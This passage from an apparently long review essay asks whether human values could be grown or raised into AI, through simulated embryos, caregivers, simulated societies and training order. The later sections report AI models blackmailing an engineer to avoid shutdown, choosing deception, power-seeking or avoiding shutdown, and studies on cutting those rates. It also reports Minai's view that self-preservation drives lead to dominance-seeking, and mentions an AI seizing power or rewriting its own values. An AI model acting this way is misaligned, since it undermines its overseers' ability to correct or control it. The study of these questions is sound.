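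*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) later extended the method to memory networks built from repeated modules, using a small network to generate the connections between modules. One task was to determine whether the last n digits of a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, for every n up to 40. Training the connections directly took 6,400 new parameters for each extra module of 80 neurons, while the generator hardly had to grow. When the modules were small, the generated networks were also less affected by random damage to the connections between modules.

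In these experiments every neuron is labelled from the start, whereas an embryo has to produce the differences between its cells. *MorphoNAS* (2025) comes closer to real growth. Its compact genome contains rules for simulated morphogens, chemicals whose concentrations guide development, and the network organises itself under those rules. But its programmers invented that genome, and nobody has yet used real human DNA to generate a working network of any size.

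### Why a small genome doesn't make values simple

Innate drives, if not all human values, may be simple enough for someone to write down, but the genome's small size is weak evidence for this. Its 775 megabytes equal only about an hour of streaming video, but Byrnes's few thousand lines of pseudocode would take perhaps 200 kilobytes, so the genome has room for a description thousands of times as long.

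Like a compressed file, the genome is also useless without something to decompress it. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the compressed middle layer of an image-generating network. The rest of the network can turn that layer's numbers into a picture of a horse, though the layer itself contains no picture. In an embryo, the cells decompress the genome. A fertilised egg starts with proteins and with chemical packaging around its DNA, which together determine which genes it can use. As the cells divide, they change which parts of the genome their descendants read.

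Physics also determines much of how an embryo develops. DNA specifies the order of a protein's building blocks, and the protein then folds by itself. Cells stick together and sheets of tissue bend without any gene describing the final shape. In a real embryo this all happens on its own, but a simulation has to calculate it or find a substitute that takes less computation.

The surroundings also contribute. In *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring*, the behavior of mouse pups with no genetic diversity varied with how much care their mothers gave them. The study was correlational, so something else about the mothers may explain the difference. Mitchell and Cheney also describe a school of biologists who treat the genome as one inherited resource among several, along with the cell, the environment and, in some species, culture. A human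 child takes in more than 775 megabytes through her eyes on an ordinary day. Some of what she later cares about, such as keeping a promise or being a good Catholic, depends on practices that other people had to teach her.

The builders of a simulated embryo would therefore need a womb with realistic nutrients and hormones, and later a society. Without these, even a perfect genome could produce a child whose values fell outside the human range. A short genome, like the one-line instruction about Go, may also have consequences that nobody can predict without running the whole process.

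### Identical animals that turn out different

Even with the same genome and the same surroundings, development doesn't give the same result twice. Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues (2020), in *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system*, studied genetically identical fruit flies. Some walked straight towards an object while others wove about, and each fly kept walking in its own way over time. The difference depended on a group of visual neurons whose wiring differs by chance between the left and right sides of the brain. *What makes each of us unique?* reports that the number of these neurons ranged from 22 to 68. The more lopsided the wiring, the straighter the fly walked. When the team made the wiring more lopsided, the flies followed objects better, which is good evidence that the wiring causes the behaviour.

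Genetically identical vertebrates also differ in behavior. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) put 26 genetically identical Amazon mollies into identical tanks right after birth and photographed them every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. On the first day, lasting differences between the fish already accounted for about 65% of the variation in their hourly swimming speeds. Fish that were fast in the first week also tended to be fast in the tenth, and the differences grew with age. Chance in development might be the cause, but Laskowski and colleagues can't rule out subtle effects of the mothers or of the hours before the fish reached their tanks.

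Learning can make genetically identical animals differ even more. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, tested flies from 90 genetic backgrounds in small mazes, where some had to learn to avoid a floor colour that came with a mild shock. Among flies with the same genes and upbringing, time spent on that colour varied more between those that had to learn to avoid it than between those that wandered freely. Each choice a fly makes affects what it experiences next, so a small early difference can lead to a larger one.

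Swimming speed and walking style aren't values, and this kind of experiment can't be done with people. But identical twins also end up with different priorities, and chance could act in far more places in a human brain than in a fly's.

Growth therefore can't reproduce a particular person, even from a perfect copy of their DNA. If development involved only 100 independent coin tosses that affected character, the chance of repeating every result would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. A scan avoids this problem because it records the results of the tosses.

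Leaving randomness out of the simulation wouldn't help. A fly grown without it might have perfectly symmetrical wiring, and the most symmetrical flies are the worst at following objects. Mitchell and Cheney consider this noise an essential part of development. The builders would have to include the right amount and check that the minds they grew varied about as much as people do. If one simulated child turned out well, they could, unlike parents, grow exactly the same child again by reusing the same random numbers and repeating its upbringing in every detail.

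### What growth simulators can do now

The most complete cell simulations are of a bacterium, JCVI-Syn3A, which researchers stripped down to 452 protein-coding genes. In 2026, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* used the average of 50 runs of a whole-cell model that follows the bacterium through its 105-minute cycle of growth and division. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a more detailed molecular model of the same bacterium, with 7,193 proteins. To keep the computation manageable, this model has half the bacterium's real diameter and about an eighth of its volume. A human cell is much larger and has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes.

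The review *Virtual cells* explains why scaling up is hard. Large networks of genes and proteins have many parameters to estimate, and some processes run far faster than others. A simulation that advanced one microsecond at a time would need about 23 trillion steps to get from conception to birth. The scanless plan tries to avoid this by training a low-compute model to imitate each compute-heavy one. Its writer cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a sign that this can work. AlphaFold is encouraging for the lowest level of the plan, but predicting how a cell full of proteins will behave is much harder than predicting the shape of one protein.

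Other programs leave out the chemistry and treat cells, or pieces of cells, as agents that follow simple rules. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) describes the growth of 5,000 simulated cortical neurons made up of 9 million agents. The programmers wrote the rules for growth and branching themselves and laid out the chemical cues in a fixed pattern. They tuned the result to match the average number of branching points and length of branches in 69 real neurons. Two neurons could match on both measures and still connect to completely different cells.

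At 1,800 agents per neuron, a human brain would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ agents. *TeraAgent* (2025) presents an engine for half a trillion, about 300 times fewer. Computers may well close that gap, but we still lack a model that derives the growth rules from the genome. Without one, a bigger simulation would only grow a bigger brain from made-up rules.

### Failed attempts that might suffer

Turing expected his first child machine to fail and planned to try others. If the child machine is a simulated human brain, each failed attempt might be an infant in pain. A project that found and fixed 200 faults one at a time could grow 200 damaged infants.

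The post's writer thinks an unhappy simulated human "may be as bad as a misaligned AI". The plan is to start with roundworms, move up gradually to humans, and compare the simulated embryo with real fetal brain tissue before going on to later stages. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) likewise count mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration as a danger to avoid, alongside unaligned AI.

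Nobody knows whether a simulated brain could feel anything. But the builders would be trying to make every cell behave like a real one, so they would have little reason to assume that only pain would be missing. Some failures could be worse than an ordinary illness. For example, a brain might have working pain circuits in the brainstem but no working connection to its simulated face or voice, leaving it unable to show distress. The builders could monitor those circuits, or block them with a simulated anaesthetic while testing everything else.

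An adult who volunteers for a scan can at least agree to the risk and say in advance when the builders should switch the copy off, but a simulated embryo can't do either.

The safest time to stop a test is before the brain can feel anything, but at that stage it has no values to check. A simulated newborn could look healthy and still turn out callous at twelve. The builders would have to raise it to find out, and stopping the test then would mean switching off a child. When a commenter raised the killing of copies, the post's writer suggested saving them so that somebody could revive them later. Storage is cheap, but the builders would have to learn how to repair the child's brain before they could responsibly restart it.

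## Raising an artificial learner with a body and caregivers

Builders can avoid simulating an embryo by starting with a learning program that already works, giving it a body and raising it. But they then have to design its inborn traits themselves, including its drives. A simulated newborn would have human drives if its cells were simulated accurately enough.

### Drives first, family second

David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues set out a careful version of this plan in 2017. They argued that if an AI imitates the essential computations of human thought, people can reasonably use what they know about humans to predict its behaviour and dangers. The builders would first work out the basic drives behind human social life and install them. A loving human family would then raise the machine. The drives have to work before the learner has concepts or language, so the builders could not install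 them as a written rule such as "be kind".

Jilk and colleagues also suggested that a learner may need social drives to become intelligent. A child who wants company spends years listening to people and watching what they do. If a robot needs the same motive, companies would have a commercial reason to install it as well as a safety reason. Language models have since become very capable without any obvious wish for company, which counts against the suggestion as a general rule. It might still hold for a machine that has to learn from people face to face.

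Byrnes agrees about the order but wouldn't copy human drives exactly. He thinks builders could separate the circuitry for compassion from the circuitry for spite, then turn spite down to zero and compassion up beyond human levels. In the simplified formula R = a × f × p, removing spite means treating every negative f as zero. The learner would then neither enjoy an enemy's misery nor mind it. To make it care about enemies, the builder would have to make f positive for everyone. Byrnes expects such edits to have side effects and the copying to be incomplete. He thinks builders can realistically hope to understand the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for 80% of human social behaviour.

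Any such mind would be outside the human range in some respects, so its builders would lose the simplest argument for trusting it, which is that they could predict its behaviour by looking at people. To predict what an edited or incomplete mind would do, they would need to know how drives and experience combine, and Byrnes says no one has written the textbook on that yet.

### Cannell's simulated worlds

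Cannell would use a whole society instead of a family. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, he proposes raising agents together in simulated worlds where they must cooperate and compete to survive. Each agent starts out selfish and ends up altruistic. A simple way to write that change is

U = (1 − λ)E + λB

where E is what the agent gains for itself, B is the average benefit to the others, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the agent matures. Suppose that stealing a boat would bring the agent 10 units of E and cost the others 3 units each. The agent steals it if 10(1 − λ) is greater than 3λ, which is true until λ reaches about 0.77. If its development stalled at 0.7, it would have mostly altruistic motives and still take the boat.

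Cannell admits that the timing is tricky, because an agent that changes too early may not yet understand what others want. *Blog post review*, a mostly sympathetic critique on the Bayesian Investor blog, raises the danger that an agent will resist the change if its developers wait too long.

The worlds would also test the agents. Cannell imagines low-technology fantasy worlds where agents would study magic because it gives them power. Eventually one agent might have enough power to decide the fate of its world. It could then sacrifice its own life to revive all the others, or rule forever to their detriment. Human judges would score the agents' choices, and the other agents could say which of several finished worlds they would rather live in. This is a much better test than a questionnaire, because it gives the agent power that it didn't have as a child.

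Religion could confound the test, because an agent that expected a god to reward good behaviour would have a selfish reason to behave well. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose religions don't judge people on their kindness. He concedes that human societies have tended to develop religions that do judge the dead, with the Greek philosophers and Confucianism as partial exceptions. Removing such beliefs would make the test easier to interpret, but it would also make the agents' upbringing less like the ones that gave most humans their values.

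A more basic problem is what the mature agent would try to do for people. Cannell thinks it could aim to increase their empowerment instead of learning each person's particular goals, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more options. But people often give up options for the things they care about most. If a man can choose among 16 futures, he has 4 bits of empowerment. A marriage vow that rules out half of them would leave him with 3, so an AI that maximised his empowerment would advise him against marrying.

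The *Blog post review* critique adds that a simulated village would probably reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but only a larger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. Its writer accepts that people mostly learn altruism but doesn't know how much the learning depends on genetic nudges, which evolution may have spent half a billion years refining. Builders could look for substitutes for these nudges by trial and error in many simulated worlds, though this might take too much computing power. A commenter also objects that the learner's companions must be intelligent and humanlike too, so the first agent would have nobody suitable to grow up with. Cannell suggests that people could enter the simulation to guide the early agents, which would again require human caregivers.

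### Teaching values in stages

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, compares fine-tuning a language model after pretraining to civilising an adult who grew up with wolves. Minai would instead teach values from the beginning, at a level that suits the learner's current abilities, much as people house-train a puppy before its choices become complicated.

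Before teaching starts, Minai would give the learner a mind organised enough like a human's that it and its teachers could understand each other. He would also like it to have some permanent features that limit or expose bad behaviour before it becomes dangerous. He leaves the question of which values to build in for the field to answer. He thinks any generally intelligent agent needs drives, starting with self-preservation, and that self-preservation leads to others, such as dominance-seeking. The teachers would therefore have to work against at least one of the learner's own motives from the start.

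Minai's standard is "bounded alignment", meaning that the agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect roughly the same of a well-behaved neighbour or a trained dog. Because the standard is about conduct, an agent could meet it without having human values. It is also less reassuring for software, which can be copied, than for a neighbour. If 99.99% of an agent's choices were acceptable and it made 100 choices a day that mattered to somebody, it would do something unacceptable about once every 100 days, but a million copies would together do so about 10,000 times a day.

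### Tong Tong

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has built a simulated girl called Tong Tong, which it first showed in 2024. South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* describes Tong Tong fetching a stool to straighten a frame she couldn't reach, and wiping up spilled milk without help. In a video, the institute said that Tong Tong could tell right from wrong and had "her own joy, anger and sorrow".

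The newspaper put Tong Tong's abilities at the level of a three- or four-year-old. Global Times (2025) put the first version at the level of a two- to three-year-old and version 2.0 at five to six. The institute released version 3.0 in March 2026, and He (2026), in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, again gives a mental age of five to six. Version 3.0 practises in an "AI town" with more than a hundred detailed indoor scenes and a city-sized outdoor area. It also looks for books and videos to learn from without being told to, and the institute says it shows consistent values over long conversations.

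In August 2026 the institute showed a physical robot, Tong Xiaoyu, that runs on the same architecture. Han (2026), in *“通小宇”“通像”亮相 通用智能体从虚拟仿真走入真实世界*, reports that the robot gave a slide presentation, answered people who interrupted it, and then resumed where it had stopped.

These accounts rely on the institute's own claims and mostly describe Tong Tong's abilities. A mental age of five and consistent values don't show that its values are good, since a five-year-old bully may have both. To find out whether Tong Tong's upbringing affects its values, someone would have to raise several copies differently and compare them.

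Researchers at the same institute have also shown how to give a household agent values without any upbringing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, describe an agent whose character consists of seven fixed weights, which its designers choose. It tries to maximise

w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ + … + w₇ΔV₇

added up over everything it does, where each ΔV is how much an action serves one value and each w is how much the agent cares about that value. Suppose that steadying a vase is worth 2 units of security and clearing up rubbish is worth 3 units of stewardship. An agent with weights of 0.6 for security and 0.3 for stewardship would see to the vase first (1.2 against 0.9). If the designers swapped the weights, it would start with the rubbish.

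Zhang and colleagues adapted the seven values from Schwartz's ten. They left out power, tradition and universalism, and merged benevolence with conformity into "stewardship", because the simulated home has no other people in it. These changes are sensible for the experiment, but they replace concern for other people with looking after the house. If people lived there, the agent would have no separate weight for their happiness.

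### Fish in matching tanks

Some of the best evidence that an artificial learner can acquire a social preference from its upbringing comes from *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024). The researchers put artificial fish in virtual copies of the tanks that other scientists had used to raise zebrafish. Each artificial fish had a forward-facing camera and a neural network that had to learn to turn what the camera saw into movement.

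The artificial fish got rewards only for curiosity, not for staying near one another. Roughly, they got more reward for seeing things they couldn't yet predict. The team tried four versions of this reward with the same learning method.

The first experiment measured how strongly the fish attracted one another. If a fish has N₁ companions on one side and N₂ on the other, a simple rule gives the probability that it turns towards the first side:

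P = p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p)/2

Here p is the share of time a fish spends responding to company. In real zebrafish, p was 0.01 at six days old, 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. With three companions on one side and none on the other, a six-day-old therefore turns towards them 50.5% of the time, barely above chance, and an adult 77%. The artificial fish also moved at random at first. By the end of training, they were at least as strongly attracted to company as adult zebrafish, whichever version of curiosity they had.

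Next, the team raised four orange artificial fish in one tank and four blue ones in another. They then stopped all learning and gave each fish a choice between a familiar-coloured group and an unfamiliar one. Most of the artificial fish spent nearly all of their time with the familiar colour, compared with about 62% for real zebrafish in the original study. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and those whose curiosity reward was a thousand times smaller showed a weaker preference.

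An earlier experiment, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), produced similar results. Agents learned to stay in a group only when they grew up with companions. The size of their networks and the sharpness of their vision made little difference, but agents with weak curiosity failed to group.

This is good evidence that some social behaviour doesn't need a social instinct. It fits Cannell's view, because a general drive and the right surroundings were enough. McGraw and colleagues think the fish learned to follow one another because other fish were the least predictable things in a plain tank. A robot might find its caregivers less interesting in a house with other unpredictable things, such as a television or a cat.

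To imitate a critical period, the team also stopped the fish's learning before the test. They say that curiosity should produce lasting social behaviour only if learning stops. Fish that were still learning might well have left their familiar companions to look at the strangers, who would be harder to predict.

### Whether preferring one's own group is a human value

Caring more about one's own family and friends than about strangers is a human value, close to what Schwartz calls benevolence. Most people would think it odd if a mother cared no more about her son than about a boy she had never met.

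The artificial fish didn't have that value. They stayed near fish of a familiar colour, but they couldn't help or harm one another, and their reward didn't depend on how any other fish was doing. At most they had one part of loyalty, a preference for certain companions. To find anything closer to caring, an experimenter would need to let a fish give up reward to rescue a companion.

Their preference was also much stronger than that of real fish. A robot child that avoided everyone who didn't look like its caregivers would be outside the human range in a harmful way. Varied caregivers might prevent this. In 2006 Yair Bar-Haim and colleagues showed pairs of faces to three-month-old babies. White babies in Israel looked longer at white faces and black babies in Ethiopia looked longer at black faces, but black babies in Israel, who regularly saw both, showed no preference. The study was small,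 and looking longer at a face isn't the same as valuing a person, but a builder could easily give a learner caregivers who differ in appearance, accent and age.

### Twenty years in a week

Byrnes thinks that raising a machine with human-like drives in a loving family would probably work, but he doubts that it is practical, because a brain-like AI could run much faster than a human brain. Computer chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at making computations run in parallel, the AI could still run at 1,000 times human speed and go through 20 years of experience in about a week. Byrnes stresses that the real speedup could be much lower or higher.

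Human caregivers can only interact in real time. Suppose the learner needs 5,000 hours of live contact, which is only about 41 minutes a day over a 20-year childhood. Caregivers working in shifts around the clock would still need 208 days to provide it.

| Part of the upbringing | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 20 years of experience at 1,000 times human speed | 7.3 days |
| 5,000 hours of live contact with one learner | 208 days |
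| The same hours divided among 100 copies | 2.1 days |
| 5,000 hours of video at 1,000 times normal speed | 5 hours |

The first attempt probably won't succeed, and ten childhoods in a row would take about ten weeks without live contact but almost six years with it. Byrnes worries that developers who insisted on a human family would fall far behind competitors who had persuaded themselves, rightly or wrongly, that one was unnecessary.

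Dividing the hours among copies of the AI would help a lot. Byrnes suggests that ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour, and the programmers could then merge what the copies had learned. He thinks this might teach the AI nearly as much as ten hours in a row, especially if the conversations were about different things. This method seems less suited to building a relationship. A child learns to trust her father partly because he remembers yesterday's quarrel and comes back anyway, and she couldn't learn that by meeting 100 strangers once each.

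### Learning by watching

Byrnes also suggests that the learner could get most of its social education from watching people, perhaps on YouTube, with a little live contact. He thinks Western parents overestimate how much children need direct teaching, which anthropologists have found to be rare in many cultures. People tend to imitate those they admire. Parents can't choose whom their child will admire, but the builders of an AI perhaps could, by labeling the people in the videos as admirable or not.

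In two experiments, young children learned language from live people but not from recordings. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues gave nine-month-old American babies 12 short sessions with Mandarin speakers. The babies became as good at telling two Mandarin sounds apart as babies in Taiwan. Others who got the same material on video or as sound alone learned nothing measurable. Sarah Roseberry and colleagues (2014) found that two-year-olds learned new verbs from a person in the room or on a live video call, but not from a recording of somebody talking to another child. Because the live call worked, the screen itself can't have been the problem. The children apparently needed somebody who responded to them.

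But babies can learn some things from a recording. Andrew Meltzoff reported in 1988 that 14-month-olds who had watched an adult handle a toy on television copied the action a day later. Albert Bandura and colleagues found in 1963 that nursery-school children who watched a film of an adult beating an inflatable doll became about as aggressive as children who had seen it in person. Bandura's result is more relevant to values, and it suggests that a learner could pick up bad behaviour from videos as easily as good.

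A machine may not share babies' difficulty with recordings. Babies might learn little from a video because it doesn't hold their attention, whereas a programmer can make a network process every frame. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one small child's head. The network learned to match many everyday words to the right objects without interacting with anybody. However, the child was interacting with his parents, who named things as he looked at them, so the network benefited from his conversations.

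In Byrnes's account, approval is most rewarding when it comes from someone who is paying attention to you, and people in videos are nearly always paying attention to someone else. A learner that only watched videos would get plenty of practice at sympathy but would rarely be praised or told off. It might grow up caring whether people are happy but not what they think of its methods. Imagining what admired people in the videos would think of it could partly make up for this, but the learner would probably also need real people who pay attention to it.

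### How long a childhood lasts

In January 2026 Byrnes added an argument that applies to every plan that relies mainly on upbringing. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives with them, but after years in a distant city, the adult child often finds that other habits and beliefs suit them better. An AI that keeps learning would also spend most of its life after its upbringing had ended. Byrnes starts from the assumption that its long-run values will depend on its drives and on what the real world is like, and hardly at all on its childhood.

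In the toy model, 20 unthanked acts removed most of a learned kindness. Sharing a home has only a small effect on twins once they are adults, which also suggests that the effects of upbringing can fade, although those twins mostly grew up in the same country. Minai fears that an agent's good "factory settings" could fade too, or that the agent could deliberately discard them. He hopes to prevent this by teaching values so early and thoroughly that the agent would find breaking them intolerable. That may be possible, but he gives no evidence that early lessons have this effect in a machine.

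Byrnes calls his assumption oversimplified. People from very different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and children raised in institutions show that a bad enough start can cause lasting harm. Everyone might eventually find the way of life that suited them best if they had unlimited time, but nobody does. Byrnes also expects a powerful AI to take irreversible actions early. In the toy model, 59% of the childhood value remains after five unthanked acts, and if the fifth act is to seize a power station, the values the agent would have developed later matter little.

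An AI may also be able to edit itself. A young one could rewrite its own code to make its values permanent, whether it valued honesty or had learned to despise people with a certain accent. Childhood could therefore matter far more for an AI than for a human. Builders could try to prevent such edits until they had seen how the learner turned out, but this would also stop it from protecting its good values.

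The same argument applies to a copied adult if the copy can learn. Her values might slowly shift to fit whatever drives the scan gave her, so an error in the copied hypothalamus could matter more after ten years than on the first day.

Nobody has measured how long an artificial childhood affects a learner's values. To find out, researchers could give identical learners ten different childhoods, send learners from each childhood into ten different simulated adult lives, and test their values every year. If the values of learners with the same childhood were no more alike after 20 years than those of learners with different childhoods, the effect of childhood would have worn off.

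## Whether the order of training shapes values

Researchers can already train identical artificial neural networks on different sequences of material and compare the results. Most of these experiments test whether a good curriculum makes a network more capable. Since about 2023, a growing number have tested whether the timing of moral lessons changes how a language model behaves.

### Easy lessons first

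In *Learning and development in neural networks*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1993) trained small networks to predict the next word in sentences like "the dog that the boys chase sees the cat". To predict "sees" rather than "see", a network has to retain "dog" while it processes "the boys chase". Networks with a full working memory from the start failed to learn this. Networks succeeded when Elman wiped their memory every few words at first and gradually let it last longer. He concluded that young children's limited memory may help them learn language.

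Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, couldn't reproduce the advantage of starting small. Their networks learned similar sentences well without it. When they made the sentences more realistic by limiting which nouns went with which verbs, starting small hindered learning. They suspected that the initial connections in Elman's networks were too weak for learning to get started.

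Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in 2009 under the name "curriculum learning". In one experiment, a network classified varied shapes better if it first trained on regular ones, such as squares and circles. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tested thousands of orderings on standard sets of pictures. Showing easy pictures first was hardly better than shuffling them. It did help when training time was short or when many pictures were mislabelled, perhaps because mislabelled pictures look difficult and so come late.

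BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 10 or 100 million words, is the best place to look for a benefit from training order in language. A person needs at most about 100 million words to reach native fluency. Many teams have tried sorting the text from simple to complex, but the strongest systems have mostly won by other methods. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track. That model learned by filling in blanks, and its makers changed which words they blanked out during training. This was a kind of curriculum, but it ordered the exercises rather than the text. Other strong entries combined different kinds of prediction. The competition reached its fourth edition in 2026, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on one entry, still counts the order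 of presentation among the choices that affect the result.

Simple language doesn't seem to be especially good for training models either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar. It also cites a study in which models trained on German learned syntax better from complex constructions and words better from fragments.

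Order can still matter a lot if the builder measures difficulty in the right way. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) describes sorting texts by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Models trained in that order beat models trained in random order by more than 10 percentage points on benchmarks. A parent is unlikely to think of this order, and it would probably be useless for a child. A builder who trained a machine on a school syllabus would be assuming a similarity between children and networks that these experiments don't support.

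### Early damage that later training can't repair

Some early experiences affect a network permanently. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained a network to recognise objects in blurred pictures, as if it had cataracts, and then switched to sharp ones. If they switched early, the network recovered fully. If they switched later, its accuracy stayed lower however long it went on training. The network was most sensitive to blurring during the phase when a network trained on sharp pictures improves fastest. Turning the pictures upside down for a while did no lasting harm, presumably because this preserves all the fine detail.

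The program did not imitate the chemistry that closes critical periods in animals. Achille and colleagues proposed that the network's critical period came from a loss of "information plasticity". Early in training, the network's connections rapidly take up information about the data, then settle into an arrangement that later training can refine but not easily rebuild. The team also suggested that the physical loss of plasticity in brains might result from this process rather than cause it.

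*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks whose layers only multiply and add, which makes them simple enough to analyse mathematically. When two input pathways compete, as a kitten's two eyes do, weakening one has the largest effect early in training, and the effect grows with the number of layers. This is good evidence that some critical periods need no special biology.

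Language is different. People usually find a second language harder if they start late. In 2024 Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues trained text models on one language and then another, and found no such difficulty. They could produce a human-like pattern only by making the models' connections harder to change partway through training. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, trained models on recordings of speech to children and also found no clear critical period. Models that started the second language later tended to do better in it. The models also lost their first language when training in it stopped, whereas adults who emigrate usually keep theirs.

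However, a network that seems to have forgotten a language may keep traces of it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) compares speech models with people adopted abroad as children, who can't speak their first language but have lasting traces of it. The models' early language left similar traces, which could help with later learning even when the models had no measurable skill left in that language. The models' plasticity was the same throughout, so the order of experience was enough to produce the effect.

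Artificial networks therefore resemble brains closely in early vision and much less in language. Brains also have ways to close a critical period that artificial networks lack, such as the mesh around certain neurons. Lowering a network's learning rate has a roughly similar effect, but an engineer can raise it again at any time. None of these experiments involved values, so they don't show whether values in a network would behave like vision, in which case a bad start might be impossible to correct, or like a second language, in which case a good start might not last.

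### Moral lessons during pretraining

In an early study from 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues compared training models to avoid unwanted text during pretraining with doing so afterward. The models had about 100 million parameters, which is small by current standards. An automatic scorer rated the training text for problems such as insults and private details. In the method that worked best, the researchers marked each passage as good or bad during pretraining, then prompted the model for text of the good kind. This cut unwanted text by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning to remove the unwanted behavior. But the test measured only what the models wrote, which doesn't establish whether they had learned good values.

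*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to values. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. Some models were trained on invented stories and articles in which an AI behaved well under temptation, and others on text about AIs that behaved badly. This material made up about 1% of the training text. The team then tested the models on 4,174 situations, each with a choice of two actions. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Only some of the situations resembled those in the invented stories. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

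| What the model read about AI | Situations like those in the stories | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the good stories had a much larger effect than removing the bad ones. Part of the difference persisted through later training. After identical fine-tuning, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good stories.

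More surprisingly, after fine-tuning, the model trained on the bad stories behaved better than the ordinary model. Earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

Tice and colleagues also varied the timing. Models trained on good stories throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time after fine-tuning. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as much of this material, did so 15.2% of the time. Starting early therefore made little difference, and there was no sign of a critical period at the beginning. The team had too little computing power to repeat the runs and check whether the small gap was real. The questions were also simple two-way choices, and a model can pick the decent option on such a question without being likely to act on it.

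OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers added 230,000 of the same documents between pretraining and reasoning training, a stage now called midtraining. The stories changed the model's answers to questions like those in the original study, though by less. On more realistic conversations, good and bad stories mostly had similar effects, and both sometimes made the model behave better than no stories did. When the model had to carry out tasks, the researchers couldn't tell the three versions apart. The stories may have made the model more familiar with AI misbehaviour without teaching it whether to behave well or badly.

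Anthropic had more success with different material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. In a staged test where the model could use an engineer's affair to blackmail him out of shutting it down, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic was testing its own models, but the test scenarios were quite unlike the training stories, so the models can't simply have copied their responses from them.

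Kutasov and colleagues also found that reasons mattered more than examples. Training on about 10,000 scenes in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised someone about a dilemma, worked equally well. Builders might therefore do better to check that the training includes reasons before they consider its order.

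Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) report the fullest test of timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). All the models could begin with text filtered to be safe. The safety lessons were conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request, and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. Models received these lessons from the start, after 20% of the training, after 60%, or not at all.

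The best time to start the safety lessons depended on how the team used the finished model. When the model generated text normally, starting 20% or 60% of the way through training made it least likely to go along with harmful requests. After further training on mathematics, which often weakens a model's safety behaviour, 20% was best. But when the team used a search method that discards any continuation the model itself rates as risky, starting at the very beginning was best. An early start seems to help a model recognise harm, while a slightly later one may help it refuse.

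Sam and colleagues compare this with the way children learn language and arithmetic before they hear about wars. The comparison is loose because the models that started safety lessons earlier also saw more of them. But more lessons didn't always give better results, so timing probably had some effect of its own. The early lessons did no obvious harm to ability. Models with lessons from the start averaged 37.2% on seven tests, compared with 35.6% for those that waited until 60% of the way through training.

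### The stage that sets a model's opinions

After pretraining, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They often follow this with preference training, in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns which one people liked better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had another model classify each answer's stance as supportive, neutral or opposed.

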